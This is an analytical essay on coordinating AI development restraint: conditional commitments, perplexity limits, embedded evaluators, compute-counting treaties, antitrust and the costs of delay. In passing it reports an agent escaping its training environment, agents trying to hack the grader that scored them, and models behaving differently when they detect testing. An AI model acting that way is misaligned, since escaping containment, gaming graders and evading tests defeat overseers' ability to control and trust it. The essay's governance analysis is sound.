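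How well licensing works depends on the tests a model must pass. Regulators can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a very capable system will stay under human control. A national regulator also can't license a company in another country, though it can stop that company from selling to its citizens.

### Promises that depend on other promises

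A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if named rivals do too. A developer gives up little by making one, because the promise lapses if the others refuse. In the fixed-risk version of the example, a developer should hold back if it sees more than a 32% chance that everyone else will. With four rivals, each 90% likely to keep its word, that chance is 66%. With eleven equally reliable rivals it falls to 31%, so the agreement fails. Conditional commitments therefore work best in small groups.

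OpenAI has unilaterally paused work more than once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training after a security breach in July. In September, it again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its closed training environment. OpenAI says this hurt its competitive position. These pauses suggest that a company will give up something for safety after a scare, but they don't show that it would do so for years while a rival caught up.

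Developers have committed to less in their joint promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making the accord binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even if an audit reveals that a company is careless, a voluntary accord cannot force it to slow down.

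The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has wider membership. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". But the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

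Britain hopes to bring in more of the important countries through the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The announcement from Burnham's office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use as subjects for negotiation. It is too early to say whether the compact would limit anything, but the G20 could at least bring the most important governments together, which the Paris Call did not do.

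### Agreeing where to stop

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more specific proposal on the same day as Burnham. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present such limits as a way to preserve human control while still building smarter AI.

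Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of

−ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower scores.

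Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure about a week earlier. He expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. He suggested that developers not cross an agreed limit until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

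An agreed limit would give developers a known threshold, which the Magdeburg students often lacked. But the students automatically lost money when they missed their threshold. Crossing an agreed limit would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, so someone would have to penalize developers who crossed it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

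Comparing scores between companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second seems far more capable. Developers could fix this by using the same passages and measuring loss per character.

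Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised deeper problems on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit:

- It misses much of what makes models capable. Loss describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems and write code.
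- It is easy to game. A company near the limit would have a reason to make its model look worse at predicting text than it could be.
- It would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, since they could go on improving their models that way without changing the score.

The third drawback could make a limit harmful. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing well on a task, and in the attack that worried Amodei, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded them. If a limit led companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, it might slow one kind of progress but make the resulting systems harder to trust.

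Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", whereas Kaplan's objections count against using loss alone. The other measurements could include tests of what a finished model can do, though a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The exchange is still useful because both companies have now published figures that developers usually keep secret.

### Evaluators inside the companies

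Outsiders need to see more than published scores to know whether a company is keeping its promises. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

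OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Even narrow redactions can remove important evidence from a report. METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

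That is a good reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI would not help anyone slow down. But withholding this information means rivals have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing why it reached them. METR can at least say when a company has redacted something and whether the missing material affected its findings. It also has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to judge whether both are keeping a promise without telling either how the other works. Governments could extend this arrangement to more companies.

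Evaluators also need to know what to look for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Outsiders would find these hard to judge. A company that claimed to have stopped work on more capable models, for example, should be able to show where its computing power was going instead.

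Evaluators do not reduce what a company gains by racing. If Anthropic broke a promise, METR could report it, and customers and employees might care, but METR cannot threaten the kind of government penalties that Karpf thinks make bank supervisors effective.

### Counting chips

Chips are easier to track than capabilities, because frontier training takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when larger training runs drove most progress, regulators could see which companies were scaling up by tracking their chips and energy use, and could predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

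The most detailed plan for using this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

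Rough arithmetic shows why the plan sets the chip limit so low. An H100 can perform around 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²². Someone secretly running a small cluster would therefore need a long time to train a forbidden model, unless they could link several clusters together.

Inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory and check whether their owners were training new models or only running old ones. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find the chips. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the inspectors' work. Counting only new chips would be easier, but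 each government would suspect the other of hiding old ones.

Better algorithms gradually make any such limit less useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The cluster of 16 chips would then need a week instead of two years. Progress can also come suddenly from a single idea. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was equivalent to about two years of progress.

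For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, few enough for governments to interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Enforcing this ban would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and closer to searching for a secret biological weapons programme, because a new algorithm can fit in a notebook.

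### Chips as a reason to join

Members of an agreement could refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade. A country that depended on foreign chips would then lose more by racing, and one small defector could do little as long as the suppliers kept to the agreement. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues includes such controls on countries outside it.

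American export controls have a different purpose. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips. These controls may slow China down and preserve a lead that the United States could use to proceed more cautiously. But if China expects to be denied the chips whether or not it shows restraint, the controls give it no reason to do so, unlike the ozone treaty, which let countries trade again once they joined.

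A threat to withhold chips also weakens over time, because it gives the target a reason to make its own. If China succeeded, the United States would lose its leverage and one of the easiest ways to count Chinese chips. Export controls also don't change what American companies, which lead the race, gain from racing.

### A prohibition or a slower race

Scher and colleagues combine all these measures into a prohibition on superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it through a small executive council and use their influence to bring in almost every other country. The plan has to be global because partial restraint would gain little time. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

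People could keep using current AI systems, and companies could still build narrow ones, such as software for self-driving cars. The ban could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. The council would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, then with any other means governments had to disrupt a forbidden project, presumably including sabotage or force. A ban can't survive a determined defector unless its members threaten such measures and are willing to carry them out.

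The limit of 10²⁴ operations is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. The plan would therefore bar companies from training new models on the scale of ones that people could already download.

The design mostly controls training, so part of it may also be out of date already. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a system that can largely automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing systems. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If that help continues to grow, a treaty signed in a few years may need much more intrusive inspections than the same treaty signed now.

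In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modelled Anthropic's training delay, proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Under the proposal, several companies in several countries would continue to make progress, slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six people behind the proposal, said companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

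Openness makes cheating easier to notice and leaves companies less to gain by getting ahead. In Gan's model, companies that published everything slowed down. But Scher and colleagues have reason to worry about openness, because each published algorithm makes a small hidden cluster more useful. An open slowdown would therefore probably need strict control of chips to make the openness safe. Governments would give up less than under a prohibition, which makes a slowdown easier to accept, and researchers could study better systems as they appear. But it relies on people stopping in time if those systems turn out to be dangerous.

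Neither plan has the political support it needs, and both sets of researchers admit this. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and measures to build trust. An incident hotline between the United States and China would be a modest start, and Amodei says the White House has taken steps to establish one.

### Can competitors legally slow down together?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production or improvements, because such agreements let them charge more for less. A pact to delay new AI models could look much the same to a customer. The companies would spend less on training, subscribers would wait longer for better products, and everyone in the industry might earn more. A court would have to decide whether the companies were reducing a danger, forming a cartel, or both.

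Felstead warned in June that antitrust (competition) law might prevent a coordinated pause (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). According to the same report, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

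In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption broad enough to cover talks about the pace of development could also cover talks about when to release products, and companies that learned each other's release dates could compete less hard. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

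Competition authorities could issue guidance on which conversations between companies are legal. Sharing a method for detecting deception in a model seems easy to defend, while agreeing to delay a particular release does not. A government can also avoid much of the problem by imposing the limit itself. If the law requires every developer to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the developers have not made an agreement with each other. Competition law is therefore a bigger obstacle to conditional commitments than to licensing or a treaty, and it gives companies that want to slow down a reason to ask for regulation.

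### The case against restraint

Rules that apply to everyone can still favour the companies that are already ahead. If licensing cost each developer $50 million a year, a company with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up might have to close. Axios expected critics to accuse Amodei of proposing strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. A limit on computing power could have a similar effect by stopping newcomers from training models as good as the ones the leaders already sell. A regulator could reduce this problem by exempting small training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, and by making the leaders pay for the inspections.

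Delay could also lead to more deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, six million more people would die for each year of delay. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save the same number of people on average, counting only the eight billion now alive. A twelve-year delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.9 percentage points to save as many people as would die because of it.

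People who put the danger at 10% may readily accept that trade-off, but people who put it at 0.1% should reject it. The calculation overstates the loss, since both plans would let people keep using current AI to look for cures. But it shows why someone can oppose a long delay without being greedy or careless.

Developers that refuse to sign a pact may gain the most from it. In the five-developer example, the three companies outside a pact did much better than the two inside it. If cautious developers join and reckless ones do not, the lead passes to those least likely to use it well. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up America's lead. Losing the lead is a very strong objection to a pause by one country, but a weaker one to an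 agreement that China also keeps and lets others inspect.

The most serious objection may be that restraint concentrates power in governments. Officials would track chips, question researchers and decide which ideas scientists could pursue. Two powerful states would run the council that decided when the ban ended. Scher and colleagues reply that an unregulated race might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison is persuasive only if someone is likely to build a superintelligence that obeys them. If superintelligence were much further away than expected, the world would have accepted the surveillance for little protection.

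Even supporters of a halt see some of this danger. Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but give it a medium risk of locking the world into a bad regime. They rate a national American project to build superintelligence first as high-risk for loss of control, war and lock-in. These ratings are their judgements, and people less worried about AI would score the options differently.

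Barnett and Scher also suggest building an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, inspectors and technical tools needed to stop AI development, before deciding whether to use it. This answers part of the objection about lost benefits, because AI development can continue while governments learn to count chips. It does less to address concerns about state power, since a future government could misuse the same tools. Strict limits on what inspectors may collect, and independent courts to enforce them, would matter from the start.

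### Where one good effort helps everyone

Some work on AI safety does resemble asteroid defence. A published safety method can help every developer, so governments could pool money for such research as they might for a telescope. No company would have to stop selling a product.

The money would need conditions, because some discoveries that make AI systems more reliable also make them more useful, which could speed up the race. A fund could also pay to make safety methods cheaper, so that fewer developers skip them. A regulator could then require those methods, and companies would have less reason to resist.

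Defence against systems already in circulation is another close match. Once someone publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably take back every copy, so people have to live with the model much as they live with asteroids. One capable country or company can do a lot of good by finding the software flaws the model might exploit or developing a vaccine against a disease it might help someone make. Amodei expects AI to be one of the best tools for this work.

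But attackers, unlike asteroids, can look for the weakest point in a defence. If each of 1,000 hospitals is 99.9% likely to install a software fix, the chance that at least one will not is still 63%, and an attacker needs to find only one. The fix still protects the hospitals that install it. Scher and colleagues doubt that such defences will be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may remain much cheaper to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may get the new tools first.

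These measures are worth funding even if every attempt at restraint fails. They are also the easiest for AI companies to support, because a company can sell both an AI system and the defences that system makes necessary.
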